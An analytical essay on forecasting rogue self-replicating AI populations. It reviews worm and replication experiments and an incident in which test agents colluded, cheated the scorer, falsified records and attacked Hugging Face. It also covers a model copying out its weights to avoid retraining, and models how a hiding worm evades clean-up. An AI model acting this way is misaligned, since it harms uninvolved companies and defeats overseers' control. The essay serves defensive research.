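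All of this evidence concerns criminals, who can be arrested or frightened off. Conficker's author may have feared the law from the start, since version A checked for a Ukrainian keyboard, which led some analysts to suspect that the author wanted to avoid breaking local law. If publicity then scared the author into stopping, the contest ended for a reason that might not apply to software acting on its own.

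Arrests seem to have made little difference to the number of infected machines. Conficker was already declining when police in several countries arrested people connected with the fake anti-virus scheme in 2011. Mozi's population held steady even with no operators still at large. Emotet came back even though Ukrainian police had raided suspected members of the group during the takedown.

A stronger form of the objection is that Conficker's author did the planning from outside the botnet. The copies depended on the author's messages, so defenders could cut them off from the planner by blocking domains. A self-copying AI agent that planned in every copy might have no such connection to cut.

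The need to send out instructions also gave the defenders time. Version C contained a start date about four weeks away, and the defenders used those weeks to contact the registries. Members of the working group said that if analysing the code had taken six months, it would have been far too late. A replicator that decided its next move on the day would give defenders no warning, and reading its code might not reveal the decision. For both reasons, defending against it would probably be harder than the record of human-run botnets suggests.

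In another respect, the record may make a replicator that plans for itself look harder to stop than it would be. Emotet's operators could lose almost every infected computer and start again, because they and their code were somewhere else. They also had money and could do business with other criminals. A replicator without human partners would have to keep all its planning and resources on the machines it had infected, so if defenders removed the last copy, nobody would be left to rebuild it. Defenders would lose that advantage if a person kept a copy and was willing to release it again.

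## Which strategic abilities have AI systems shown?

Conficker's copies relied on their author to plan, and defenders could cut them off from that author. Researchers have since begun to test AI agents, which might be able to replicate without such an author. In an AI agent, a language model chooses an action, runs it on a computer, reads the result and chooses again. In most tests, researchers tell the agent to copy itself or attack, so the results show whether it can do so, but not whether it would do so without being told. The tests also provide more evidence about planning and coordinating than about hiding and responding, because hardly any of them include a defender who reacts.

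### Planning an attack and a copy

*AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, a June 2026 paper by a team led from the University of Toronto, describes the most complete test so far. The team built a worm around an open-weight model, one whose *weights* (the numbers that determine its behaviour) anyone can download. The model was small enough to run on a single graphics processor (GPU). The team released the worm 15 times on an isolated network of 33 simulated machines, and had given each machine at least one known type of weakness. The worm had no map of the network or list of the weaknesses.

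Over seven days without human help, the worm correctly identified an average of 31.3 weaknesses, took full control of 23.1 of the 33 machines and started a working copy of itself on 20.4. Some copies belonged to the seventh generation. The paper's figure of 73.8% for the share of the network exploited is the number of machines controlled divided by the number of weaknesses identified. The worm controlled 70% of the machines.

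Every copy of Code Red made the same attack on every address, whereas the Toronto worm writes a plan for each target, checks it against a record of what has already failed there, takes one step and summarises the outcome before planning again. It could also use new information. Three machines had weaknesses that became public only after the model's training ended, and the worm, given published advice to read, took control of them in 41 of 67 attempts. If a defender patches one weakness, the worm can therefore still look for others.

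Some of this planning came from the researchers' own software. On its own, the model kept repeating failed approaches, so the software made it drop them after a while. The software also stopped the model from starting a stage before it had finished the previous one. The researchers supplied ready-made tools for copying because the model made too many errors doing that part alone.

The model was better at choosing an attack than at carrying it out. Its attempts to take over a machine succeeded 44% of the time. In two thirds of the failures, it found the right weakness and picked a suitable method but wrote faulty code. The researchers expect this to improve as models get better at programming, which seems likely.

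However, these plans rarely had to extend beyond the current target. The worm's goal was to take over as many machines as possible, and it was not penalized for being noticed. It never had to weigh spreading now against discovery later, as the malware in the optimal-control models does, so the experiment can't show how well it would have made that choice.

### What rose from 6% to 81%?

Palisade Research, an AI safety group in Berkeley, published a simpler test a month earlier in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026). The researchers told agents to break into a specified server, find login details and set up a working copy of a model there. The server had one easy weakness and nothing to detect or block intruders. Excluding runs in which the agent refused, the success rate rose from 6% with Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, to 81%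 with Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026.

The counts at each stage show where the improvement came from:

| Model | Runs without a refusal | Took control of the server | Copied the model's files | Got the copy working |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 36 | 36 | 8 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 | 37 | 32 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36 | 35 | 35 | 29 |

All three models broke in nearly every time, so the server was too easy a target to show any progress in hacking. Nearly all of the rise came from moving and installing a large piece of software, although The Decoder's *AI agents that hack computers and replicate themselves* reports that the researchers link it to better hacking and coding. With only 36 runs, the true overall success rate for Opus 4.6 could plausibly be anywhere from about 65% to 90%.

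Leaving out refusals changes the success rate more for some models than for others. Opus 4.6 refused 4 of 40 runs, while GPT-5.4 refused 46 of 82, so GPT-5.4's reported success rate of 33% falls to 15% when refused runs are included. The lower figure is a better estimate of how often the model would succeed if someone simply asked. Air and colleagues found that refusals were inconsistent and depended on the request's wording, so they are unlikely to be much of an obstacle to a determined attacker.

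They also tested chains, in which each copy attacks the next machine. A Qwen model that received one prompt in Canada copied itself to machines in the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours 41 minutes, breaking in through a different weakness each time. The prompt contained no instructions for exploiting any of these weaknesses. But in the larger set of runs, chains often failed. A bigger Qwen model succeeded 19% of the time against the first server, 9% against the second and 6% against the third. At those rates, about one chain in a thousand would get past all three if each copy had only one attempt, and more would if copies could keep trying.

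Researchers at Fudan University had earlier tested the copying without the break-in, by telling the agent to copy itself and giving it direct access to the destination. Air and colleagues cite a 70% success rate for Qwen2.5-32B under these conditions. The Fudan group reported that 11 of the 32 systems it tested could copy themselves. These results concern software installation, which is also where Palisade's agents improved most.

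The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested the components of self-replication separately. In 2025 Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues introduced RepliBench, a set of 86 tasks that cover obtaining resources, copying out a model's weights, setting up on new computers and staying there. They concluded that the five leading models they tested were not yet a credible threat but could do many of the components. According to Air and colleagues, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a better than even chance of succeeding within ten attempts in 15 of the 20 task families. That is a fairly low bar, because an agent that succeeds in 7% of its attempts will reach it, but it may be suitable for a replicator, since many copies can make many attempts.

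The success rate AISI measured for AI replication rose from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025. Its newer results, from December 2026, cover breaking into a network and involve no copying. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes the test, a simulated company network called Zero Energy with no deliberately planted way in. AISI gave the agents only a goal. Two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, reached the goal in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. GPT-6.2 Astra typically took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

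This is better evidence of planning than either worm experiment provides. The successful models formed hypotheses about how the network worked, designed experiments to test them, and built their own tools. RFJ's *OpenAI pulvérise un test de cybersécurité ultra difficile* (2026) reports that AISI had spent five months building and securing the network and had expected it to remain difficult for some time. But a mistake in the router made the task easier by letting the agents reach protected services without first breaking into the outer machines.

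### Do AI systems try this without being told?

An ability matters less if no system uses it unprompted. Air and colleagues say that AISI has seen no spontaneous attempts at self-replication in its tests, even as the success rate rose. But the Fudan group reported some cases of a system copying itself without explicit instruction. Air and colleagues also cite a study in which over half of the models tested tried to replicate when they had access to a computer cluster and were under pressure to keep a service running.

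These findings are compatible, because an agent may copy itself if copying helps it reach some other goal. A forecaster would need to know what goals people give agents and what access those agents have. In any case, a person who releases a worm can supply the goal. Palisade's researchers treat deliberate release and an agent acting on its own initiative as separate threats, and think an agent acting on its own initiative faces more obstacles, such as getting hold of its own weights.

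### Where does the planning happen?

To plan on its own, a copy needs a computer powerful enough to run its model. Only 5 of the 33 machines in the Toronto network counted as having a GPU. Copies on the other machines had to query a model running elsewhere, so a defender could have stopped them from planning by blocking that traffic.

In the main Toronto experiments, all copies of the worm used a shared pool of GPUs that the researchers provided, so the experiments didn't test whether the worm could set up new models as it spread. In a separate test with real GPUs attached, the worm set up a working model and launched a copy in 22 of 32 attempts. Palisade's Qwen agents carried their own weights to each new machine, so every copy could plan for itself. The Claude and GPT agents couldn't copy their own weights, which aren't public, so they installed a Qwen model instead. The agent with an 81%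 success rate was therefore copying a different model from the one it ran on.

*AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, October 2026) describes experiments at Anthropic with much cheaper hardware. One experiment used eight simulated Android devices, each with an access point deliberately left open. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers* reports that the open-weight model GLM-5.2 set up a model on all eight devices in four of five trials and on seven in the other. But GLM-5.2 has 744 billion parameters and ran on a separate server, while the model it installed, Llama 3.1 8B, is about one ninetieth of the size. None of the other open-weight models tested could complete the sequence without GLM-5.2 directing it.

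Zhou and Freeman find that models of 30 billion parameters or fewer can do many of the individual steps but make mistakes when combining them. If small models keep improving at their past rate, Zhou and Freeman expect one to reach GLM-5.2's level by the end of 2026. Speed would still be a problem. Fifteen cheap TV boxes working together ran a 26-billion-parameter model at 0.39 tokens (words or parts of words) per second, or very roughly a thousand words an hour. At that speed, setting up one new copy would take 71 to 150 hours. A replicator this slow could still plan, but a defender who made changes every day would usually stay ahead of it.

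### Coordinating with other copies

The Toronto worm's copies worked together in several ways. Each reserved a target before attacking it, so that no two copies attacked the same machine at once. They shared any passwords they found, and a new copy learnt from its parent which targets were left. If one copy failed against a difficult machine, another could try later with a fresh plan. This coordination was effective, but the researchers had programmed it, so the experiment doesn't show that a worm would develop it on its own.

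Its results are also a small reason for caution about applying the SI model to such a worm. Infections grew roughly linearly at first, whereas the model predicts exponential growth. With only 33 machines and a rule against attacking the same one twice, extra copies may have had too few machines left to attack. A larger network might give a different curve.

The best evidence of coordination that nobody planned comes from an incident at OpenAI in July 2026. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test in which an agent has to exploit a given flaw in a program and retrieve a secret string as proof. It launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them isolated from one another. Errors in the test made some agents' tasks impossible. While looking for a way to cheat, these agents noticed traces of other agents on a shared server and began leaving messages there.

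OpenAI let three outside researchers examine what happened next. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The attack seems to have been mainly an attempt to find out how the test's automatic scorer worked. (Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) speaks of "thousands" of agents on the message board, which is more than the investigators counted.)

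The agents divided up the work. About ten hours after the board opened, a newly arrived agent began assigning tasks, and in its active periods it sent about 10% of all assignments. Recipients often passed parts of their assignments on to other agents. Of 30 agents the investigators picked at random, 9 had received work that originated with this coordinator. The agents also developed signals for claiming a task, pausing it or objecting to it. Together, they reached milestones that none could have reached alone.

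Some agents ran experiments that risked failing their own task to learn something useful to the others. This is some evidence on the earlier question of whether copies would restrain themselves for the good of the population, but it is limited. Some of the agents that took these risks had little to lose, because they believed the scorer would disqualify them anyway. The agents also shared an interest in finding a general method of cheating, which would help them all. Copies that competed for the same computers might behave differently.

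These agents weren't replicators, because OpenAI had launched all of them and the message board grew as new agents found it. The investigators spent only six days on OpenAI's premises, had to delegate much of the reading to AI agents they describe as often unreliable, and were missing a small part of the agents' communication. These limits affect details such as the share of messages on each subject more than the main finding that hundreds of agents organised themselves.

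Forecasts can change greatly when agents share what they learn. Suppose that each of 700 agents has a 1% chance of finding a way round a new defence. If they are isolated, about seven will get through. If the first to succeed tells the others, there is a 99.9% chance that all 700 will get through. Tests against single agents would measure the 1% correctly, but a forecast that assumed the agents were isolated would be far too low if they could communicate.

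### Responding and hiding

The Toronto worm had no instructions to change its own code, but it did so several times after an attack or a copy had failed, sometimes to get past a security control on the machine. The agents in AISI's test also got past automatic protection. RFJ reports that AISI thinks this ability to adapt played a notable part in their success. Of the five kinds of replicator, these agents were at least the learning kind. Neither experiment included anyone who noticed what the agents were doing and changed the defences in response.

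There is much less evidence about hiding, partly because the Toronto researchers deliberately left out anything that would conceal their worm. Wijk and colleagues found small falsifications in about 7% of the agents' records they evaluated, but that doesn't show how long a replicator could escape people looking for it.

### Would it work on a guarded network?

Security specialists doubt that these results would carry over to real companies. Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine* quotes Jamieson O'Reilly, an offensive security expert, who compared Palisade's test environments to "soft jelly". He thinks that the outcome would look far less frightening on a network with even a medium level of monitoring, and that sending 100 gigabytes to every newly hacked machine would almost certainly expose the agent.

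Palisade's researchers accept much of this. In their paper, they list the missing defences and say that real applications rarely expose login details as their servers did. They also suggest that the main bottleneck outside the laboratory would be finding vulnerable servers with suitable GPUs. A public simulator extrapolates from their results, and they say its estimates are an upper limit.

They dispute the point about detection, arguing that companies that work with AI routinely move large models, and that a copy takes only 30 to 60 minutes to set up, while the median organisation takes ten days to detect an intruder. The last comparison is not very convincing, because moving the 119 gigabytes of the larger Qwen model in an hour requires a steady 33 megabytes per second, and the ten-day figure presumably includes many intruders who moved far less data. A worm might stand out on an ordinary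 office network but go unnoticed at an AI company.

The Toronto researchers also acknowledge that their worm faced a passive target, with no antivirus software or active firewall, and that every machine on the network was vulnerable, which they call artificial. They argue that these limits affect how mature their worm is, not whether such worms are possible. That is reasonable, but forecasting spread also requires knowing its rate. If only one machine in ten were vulnerable and the worm couldn't tell which, it would waste nine attempts out of ten, and its transmission rate would fall to about a tenth.

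Monitoring could matter even more, because the worm relied on retrying after failures. If each attempt on a machine independently had the worm's 44% success rate, five attempts would succeed at least once with a probability of 94%. But if the defender had a 50% chance of noticing each failed attempt, and locked the worm out on noticing one, the worm's chance of taking the machine would be only 0.44/(1 − 0.56 × 0.5), or 61%, even if it kept trying until then. In reality the attempts weren't independent, since about ten machines in each run were still uncaptured after a week. But noticing one failure might also lead a defender to protect the rest of the network.

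AISI's December result partly answers O'Reilly's doubts. Zero Energy was a hardened network, so weak targets no longer explain everything AI agents have achieved. However, no security team was watching the network, and AISI had switched off the models' safeguards. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that Peter Haigh, of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, sees no evidence in the test that a model could evade a capable security operations team. He also said the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones. O'Reilly's doubt about monitoring therefore remains, at least for organisations that monitor their networks well.

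### Adapting to an obstacle or anticipating a defender

An obstacle stays the same while an agent works on it, so the agent can try one approach after another and lose only time when one fails. A defender, however, can learn from those failures. Getting past an obstacle, even by a clever method, therefore doesn't show that an agent can prepare for a countermeasure before it appears.

Two cases come closer. Air and colleagues cite an experiment with Claude 3 Opus, an older model. Researchers trained it on documents saying that it would be retrained to comply with harmful requests. It then copied out its own weights in 35% to 80% of trials, compared with 0.5% without that training. The model was responding to a move its developer had not yet made, but the researchers had told it what the move would be, so it didn't have to work that out.

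The agents in the Hugging Face incident had to predict for themselves how they would be scored, and they got it wrong. Within hours of opening the message board, they had worked out how to produce the right flag for any of their tasks. They didn't just submit the flags, because they had read the paper about the test and concluded that the scorer would also check how they had obtained them. As far as Wijk and colleagues know, OpenAI had never put that check in place. The agents spent days trying to get around the check they expected, and the attack on Hugging Face grew out of that work.

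The agents were anticipating a defence, although they were mistaken about it. An ordinary forecast would have failed here because their behaviour depended on the defences they expected. A modeller who knew exactly which defences existed would have predicted that the agents would submit their flags and stop. Bluffing about defences may also be risky, since in this case an imaginary check led hundreds of agents to attack a company that had nothing to do with their tasks.

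It was also a single round, in which the agents tried to learn about the scorer but the scorer didn't change in response. None of the experiments described here tested a replicator over repeated rounds against a defender who revises the defences after seeing what it did. They don't show whether current systems could keep finding good replies as the defences change, or could tell a real weakness from a trap left by the defender.

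The Toronto network would suit a first test. In half of the runs, researchers could tell the worm that defenders will patch a particular weakness on the fourth day, then compare its behaviour on the first three days with the other runs. If the warned worm used that weakness early, or set up copies that didn't depend on it, it would be planning for the patch. Researchers could then let the defender study each week's attack and change the defences before running the worm again with its memory intact. A worm that anticipates these changes should lose less just after each one than a worm that only learns from them, which should do worse at first and then recover.

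## What can a forecast of a rogue AI population still say?

Without results from an experiment like that, a forecaster has to either guess how a rogue AI would adapt or leave adaptation out. A rogue AI is an AI system that runs and acts outside any developer's or operator's control. Four existing projections deal with how many rogue AIs there might be or how far one could spread, and all of them hold some part of the contest fixed.

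### What the projections hold fixed

According to The Decoder, Palisade's public simulator combines the replication times and success rates from Palisade's experiments, assumes an unlimited supply of targets, and projects that Opus would produce 13,000 copies within 12 hours. A simple calculation gives a similar number. If every copy makes an attempt every 45 minutes, the middle of the range that Air and colleagues report, and 81% of attempts succeed, the population grows 1.81-fold in each of the 16 rounds that fit in 12 hours, and 1.81¹⁶ is about 13,300.

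This assumes that the 81% applies to every copy and every target. If only one target in ten were usable, the population after 12 hours would be three or four. The rate also can't apply to the copies that Opus 4.6 made in the experiments, because those were Qwen models, which succeeded only 19% of the time. An Opus agent that kept installing Qwen copies, with those copies spreading at Qwen's rate, would have produced about 65 in 12 hours. Palisade's upper limit holds only for agents no better than the ones it tested. An agent that always succeeded and took 30 minutes per copy would reach a population of nearly 17 million in the same 12 hours.

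*AI 2027 - Rogue Replication Timeline* (Ånestrand, 2025) is a story, not a simulation. It is a variant of AI 2027, a scenario of very fast AI progress by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In Ånestrand's version, a capable model becomes freely available in mid-2026, and some people release copies with money and instructions to replicate. About 100,000 rogue AIs are running by November 2026, about a million in early 2027 and 1.7 million by mid-2027. Of the first 100,000, 70% exist to earn money, 20% wage cyberwarfare, 7% have miscellaneous goals and 3% are destructive.

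Both sides adapt in this story. For example, governments make cloud companies check who their customers are, and the rogue AIs get around the checks by hacking, stealing identities or paying people to help. But the story follows only the responses that Ånestrand chose for each side, and the counts depend on them. If rogue AIs expected a large population to provoke a crackdown, they might keep their numbers down, and the count for mid-2027 would then be far too high.

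METR, a non-profit that tests what AI agents can do, introduced *rogue replication* as a threat model in November 2024. Air and colleagues describe the threat as autonomous agents that acquire resources and evade shutdown. A year later, in a report on OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR called it very unlikely that OpenAI's agents would be capable of this within six months if progress stayed on trend. The agents would have to get and keep computing power while police and fraud teams worked against them, and METR thought that would take much more reliability than it expected them to have.

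That judgement is about what an agent can do, not what it would choose to do, but it assumes that the agent shows its full ability when tested. METR saw no sign that the model was underperforming on purpose, though it described this evidence as weak. It also relied on OpenAI's assurance that training had given the model no incentive to hide relevant information.

METR has since changed its view of the risk. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covers agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It concludes that they could plausibly have started small "rogue deployments", groups of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but could not have made them highly robust. METR expected the plausible robustness of such deployments to increase substantially within months. The report's finding is compatible with the earlier one, because starting a small deployment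 inside a company is easier than surviving outside one.

The projection closest to an ordinary epidemic model comes from *AgentWorm* by Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026). They built a worm for OpenClaw, a platform on which people run AI agents that can send messages and use other software. The worm is a set of instructions that an agent adds to its own settings and then passes on to other agents. It succeeded in 63% of 2,250 trials with five language models, with success rates ranging from 40% for Kimi-K2.5 to 84% for Minimax-M2.5.

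Zhang and colleagues project the worm's spread through 40,000 agents. They assume that in each cycle, every infected agent meets five others and people clean either 5% or 50% of infected agents. Depending on the model, 95–97% of agents remain infected in the long run with 5% clean-up, and 37–58% with 50%. The researchers conclude that more frequent clean-up alone can't prevent large-scale infection. Their projection has the worm behave the same way at both levels of clean-up.

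### What if the worm hides?

In the SIS model, the share of agents infected in the long run is 1 − c/b, where b is the rate of infection and c the rate of clearance. Zhang and colleagues derive these from what happens in one cycle. If each infected agent initially causes n new infections and people clean a share x of infected agents, then

b = ln(1 + n),  c = −ln(1 − x)

For Kimi agents, n is 5 × 0.40 = 2, so b = ln 3 = 1.10. If people clean 70% of infected agents per cycle, which is more than in either published scenario, then c = −ln(0.3) = 1.20. Clean-up is then faster than infection, and the worm dies out. By the same formula, any clean-up rate above two thirds would be enough for Kimi agents, and any rate above 81% for Minimax agents. So more frequent clean-up can work in this model, contrary to what Zhang and colleagues conclude, but it may not be practical. In one trace, an agent passed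 the worm on within two minutes of receiving it. If a cycle is that short, only automated clean-up could be fast enough.

These thresholds apply to a worm that doesn't react. If the worm hides and this halves the clean-up rate to 35%, c falls to 0.43 and the infected share settles at 61%, or about 24,000 agents. But if hiding also cuts new infections from 2 per cycle to 0.5, b falls to 0.41, below c, and the worm dies out.

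| What the worm does | New infections per cycle | Share cleaned per cycle | Early growth factor per cycle | Infected in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spreads openly | 2 | 70% | 0.90 | 0% |
| Hides at no cost | 2 | 35% | 1.95 | 61% |
| Hides and tries each target once | 1.1 | 35% | 1.37 | 42% |
| Hides and loses three quarters of its spread | 0.5 | 35% | 0.98 | 0% |

The growth factor is (1 + n)(1 − x), so the worm persists only if n is greater than x/(1 − x). At 35% clean-up, it needs more than 0.54 new infections per cycle. A worm that halves its clearance in this way can lose up to 73% of its spread and still persist. Whether the forecast is for extinction or 24,000 infected agents depends on how much spread the worm loses by hiding this well.

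The experiments give some idea of how much spread a worm would lose by being quieter. The worm could try each target up to three times, and with Kimi agents its success rate was 22% after one attempt and 40% after all three. A quieter worm that tried only once would cause 5 × 0.22 = 1.1 new infections per cycle, as in the third row of the table. The experiments don't show how much harder this worm would be to find, so the 35% in that row is a guess.

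Zhang and colleagues also adapted the worm to Hermes Agent, a platform that scans add-ons for suspicious patterns. Every adapted version got past the scanner, but overall they succeeded in only 57% of trials, compared with 91% for the similar attack on OpenClaw. The same proportional drop in the example would cut new infections from 2 to 1.25 and leave 47% of agents infected. This is only a rough guide to how much hiding would slow the worm's spread, because Hermes differs from OpenClaw in other ways and evading a scanner isn't the same as evading a clean-up. The researchers also did the adapting themselves.

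Even the starting value of n is doubtful. Zhang and colleagues count a trial as a success only if the worm installs itself, runs its harmful payload and passes itself on, but the worm can spread without running the payload. Kimi agents passed it on in 55% of trials. That rate gives 2.75 new infections per cycle, at which 70% clean-up would leave about 9% of agents infected even if the worm never hid. When the researchers blocked the payload with one of OpenClaw's built-in controls, the overall success rate fell to zero, so the projection would show no spread, but the worm still passed itself on in 70% of trials.

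### Which results survive an opponent that adapts?

A forecast can still set a fairly reliable upper limit on the size of a rogue AI population. Each of the smaller Qwen models that Air and colleagues used needs one GPU, which they price at $1–2 an hour. At that price, renting machines for 100,000 copies would cost $0.9–1.8 billion a year, and the copies couldn't lower that cost by hiding, coordinating or planning. If a forecaster can show that rogue AIs could earn or steal at most $100 million a year for rent, then the AIs can rent machines for no more than about 11,000 copies.

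But a planner can try to get around a ceiling. It might break into machines instead of renting them, and then the limit would be the number of vulnerable machines with enough computing power. It might also switch to a smaller model and fit more copies on the same hardware, so a ceiling on computing power is more reliable than one on the number of copies. A ceiling on hosts can also be too low if the replicator can move to a new kind of host. The AgentWorm projection stops at 40,000 because roughly that many OpenClaw agents are active, but the worm also worked on Hermes after the worm's designers adapted it.

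Conditional statements can also remain true if the condition covers what the replicator might do. Zhang and colleagues found that the worm never succeeded when OpenClaw agents ran in a sandbox, a sealed-off environment whose contents disappear at the end of each session. Because the worm couldn't save itself there, the statement "if every agent runs in a sandbox, this worm can't persist" remains true even if the worm changes its timing or wording. The statement would be false if the worm escaped the sandbox, which the researchers mention as a remaining risk.

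Thresholds fitted before the replicator adapts no longer hold afterwards. In the example, the two-thirds threshold for clean-up was correct while the worm was in the open but became useless once it hid.

Elimination dates are even more fragile, because they also assume that nothing changes before the last agent is gone. With 70% clean-up, 100 infected agents fall by 10% per cycle, and an ordinary forecast puts elimination at about 44 cycles. After 20 cycles, 12 agents are left. If the worm then learns to hide without slowing its spread, the infected population returns to 100 in a little over three cycles. The forecaster could have measured the first 20 cycles perfectly and still had no warning of this.

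Point forecasts of population have the same weakness more obviously, because a small change in the growth rate compounds over many rounds and a planner can choose to make that change. This applies equally to the 1.7 million in Ånestrand's story and the 13,000 in Palisade's simulator.

### Four ways to forecast an opponent

Modelling what the replicator wants, the economists' answer to the Lucas critique, is one possible remedy, but forecasters have at least three others.

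A *worst-case bound* estimates the most a replicator could do, without predicting what it will do. METR used one in its report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. It measures ability by time horizon, the length of task an agent has a 50% chance of completing, where length is the time a skilled human would need. METR resampled its data many times to get a range of plausible growth rates for OpenAI's models, allowed for the possibility that OpenAI had equally capable models before releasing them, and extended the growth curves to April 2026. It then took the value that only 2.5% of the curves exceeded, which was 13 hours 25 minutes. Most other extrapolation methods gave less than 20 hours, still below what METR thought rogue replication would require.

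Agents usually do worse in messy real settings than on tests like these, so the bound has some slack. But METR says it can't rule out a break in the trend, such as one caused by an algorithmic breakthrough, and that it had been making such projections for only about eight months. A bound that allows for every possible break may be too loose to guide defenders, since it could range from none of their machines being infected to all of them.

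Bounds are most useful for comparing defences. In the AgentWorm example, suppose that hiding always halves the clean-up rate. Even defenders who clean every open copy would clean only half of the hidden ones, and a hidden worm persists if it causes more than one new infection per cycle. The worm that tries each target once causes 1.1 per cycle, so no amount of this kind of clean-up is certain to work. But sandboxing more than half of all agents would make the worm die out if clean-up removes half of the infected Kimi agents per cycle. If hiding pushes clean-up down to 5%, defenders would need to sandbox 97%. A defender who can't tell how well the worm might hide can aim for the higher figure.

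*Equilibrium models* let the replicator choose its best response, as in the malware games, so they predict how it will adapt before it does, but they assume the modeller knows its goal. Suppose defenders clean 20% of openly infected agents per cycle but only 10% of hidden ones, and that hiding again cuts the new infections each infected agent causes per cycle, from 2 to 1.1. Starting from one agent, the open worm has infected about 80 after five cycles and the hidden one about 24, but in the long run the open worm settles at 80% of all agents and the hidden one at 86%. A replicator with a deadline should therefore spread openly, and one that wants the largest lasting population should hide. The model can't predict which will happen without knowing the goal, and Ånestrand's story has at least four kinds of goal at once.

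Modellers can put probabilities on a replicator's goals, as adversarial risk analysis does, but for a rogue AI there may be little evidence to base those probabilities on. Equilibrium models also assume that the replicator reasons well, so they would not have predicted that the agents in the Hugging Face incident would plan around a check that apparently didn't exist. I still expect these models to be useful in narrow contests, such as deciding when to release a patch, where most plausible goals require the replicator to avoid removal.

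*Repeated exercises* use a real opponent instead of assumptions about one. METR's 2026 assessment is a step in this direction. It drew partly on a red-teaming exercise, in which people play the attacker, and METR designed the process to be repeated regularly, with another round tentatively planned for late 2026. An exercise with an adaptive opponent would go further by letting each side study the last round before the next.

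Such results go out of date quickly, and they describe only the opponents who took part. If 20 independent exercises end without an escape, the true chance of one could still be as high as 14%, and a more capable opponent could escape more often than that. An AI system might also hold back if it recognised the exercise. Evaluators also depend on AI companies for access. The companies in METR's pilot could withdraw silently before approving the release of their information, and METR says its need for good relations with them affected some of its judgement calls.

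The remaining method is to make *forecasts conditional on named responses*. Each row of the AgentWorm table is one such forecast, which lists what the defenders do, how the worm responds and where the infection ends up. A forecaster can also say in advance which observations would distinguish the rows. For example, if clean-up teams find fewer infected agents while planted test infections show that their searches are getting worse, the worm is probably hiding.

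With two options for each side, however, six rounds produce 4,096 branches. The response that matters may still be one that nobody listed, and readers who want a single number will tend to quote the most alarming branch. Assigning probabilities to the branches again requires guessing the replicator's goals. Even so, this method suits the problem best, because an unexpected response makes one branch irrelevant without discrediting the others. Exercises can show which branches to include, and a worst-case bound is the better guide where a mistake would be irreversible.

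### Can defenders turn planning to their advantage?

A replicator that plans is in some ways easier to influence than one that doesn't. No threat could have slowed the Code Red worm, whereas the attacker in the FlipIt game gives up if the defender resets often enough.

Deterrence by punishment is harder. Suppose an attack works half the time and gains the replicator 10 units when it does. The other half of the time, defenders notice and destroy something the replicator values. The threat deters the attack only if that loss is worth more than 10 units. A single copy on a stolen machine may have nothing that valuable to lose. The money-making AIs in Ånestrand's story have income and rented computers, so defenders could threaten them more effectively than they could threaten the destructive 3%. The threat must also depend on what the replicator does. If defenders intend to destroy every copy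 they find, a copy gains little by holding back, so a policy of eradication weakens deterrence.

Some replicators would have people behind them, and the law can deter people. Experts quoted in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* were more concerned about criminals using AI agents to automate known hacking techniques than about AI acting out of control on its own. But the history of botnets suggests that arrests do little to stop copies that are already running.

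Ånestrand's story ends with a settlement that gives the most capable rogue AI territory in space. The AI's opponents have greater resources, but it gets a deal because both sides recognise the risk of mutual destruction. A real settlement would need someone who could commit all the copies to its terms, and a way for each side to check that the other was keeping to them. Defenders can't verify a promise to stop copying if they can't rule out hidden copies. The replicator has to believe that the defenders will keep their word once they are stronger. Giving replicators concessions in return for not copying themselves would also reward anyone who made more of them.

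Defenders can also deceive the replicator, which doesn't require any agreement. In the earlier example, a worm that could hide without any drawback infected 61% of agents. Now one agent in ten is a decoy that can't catch the worm and reports any agent that tries to infect it, and defenders clean every reported agent. With five contacts per cycle, an infected agent has a 41% chance of meeting at least one decoy. The infected share then settles at about 7%, and with 15% decoys the worm dies out. A worm that suspects decoys might make fewer contacts, but that would also slow its spread. Decoys don't help if the worm can tell them from real agents.

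Deception also makes the other two approaches harder, because threats and offers work only if the replicator believes them. If a defender is known for bluffing, the replicator may mistake a genuine truce offer for another trap.

Defenders can use AI too. The Decoder reports that Palisade expects AI agents to eventually dominate both sides of cybersecurity, and it calls the balance between them an open question. If AI doubles both the infection and clearance rates in the SIS model, the threshold and the long-run infected share stay the same, but everything happens twice as fast. Any step that still needs a person, such as a court order or a decision to disconnect a network, then accounts for a larger share of the delay.

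Defenders have some lasting advantages. They can usually get the most capable models first, they have far more computing power, and they can change the systems that a replicator has to run on. But they may not use these advantages. OpenClaw already includes the sandbox that stopped the worm completely, yet Zhang and colleagues examined configuration files that people had published online, including 14 from active deployments, and found none that had turned it on. Public files may not be typical. Inconvenience is a plausible reason for leaving such controls off. One operator complained that a different safeguard, which asks for approval before running commands, took up 20 to 30 minutes a day, and switched to a weaker setting.
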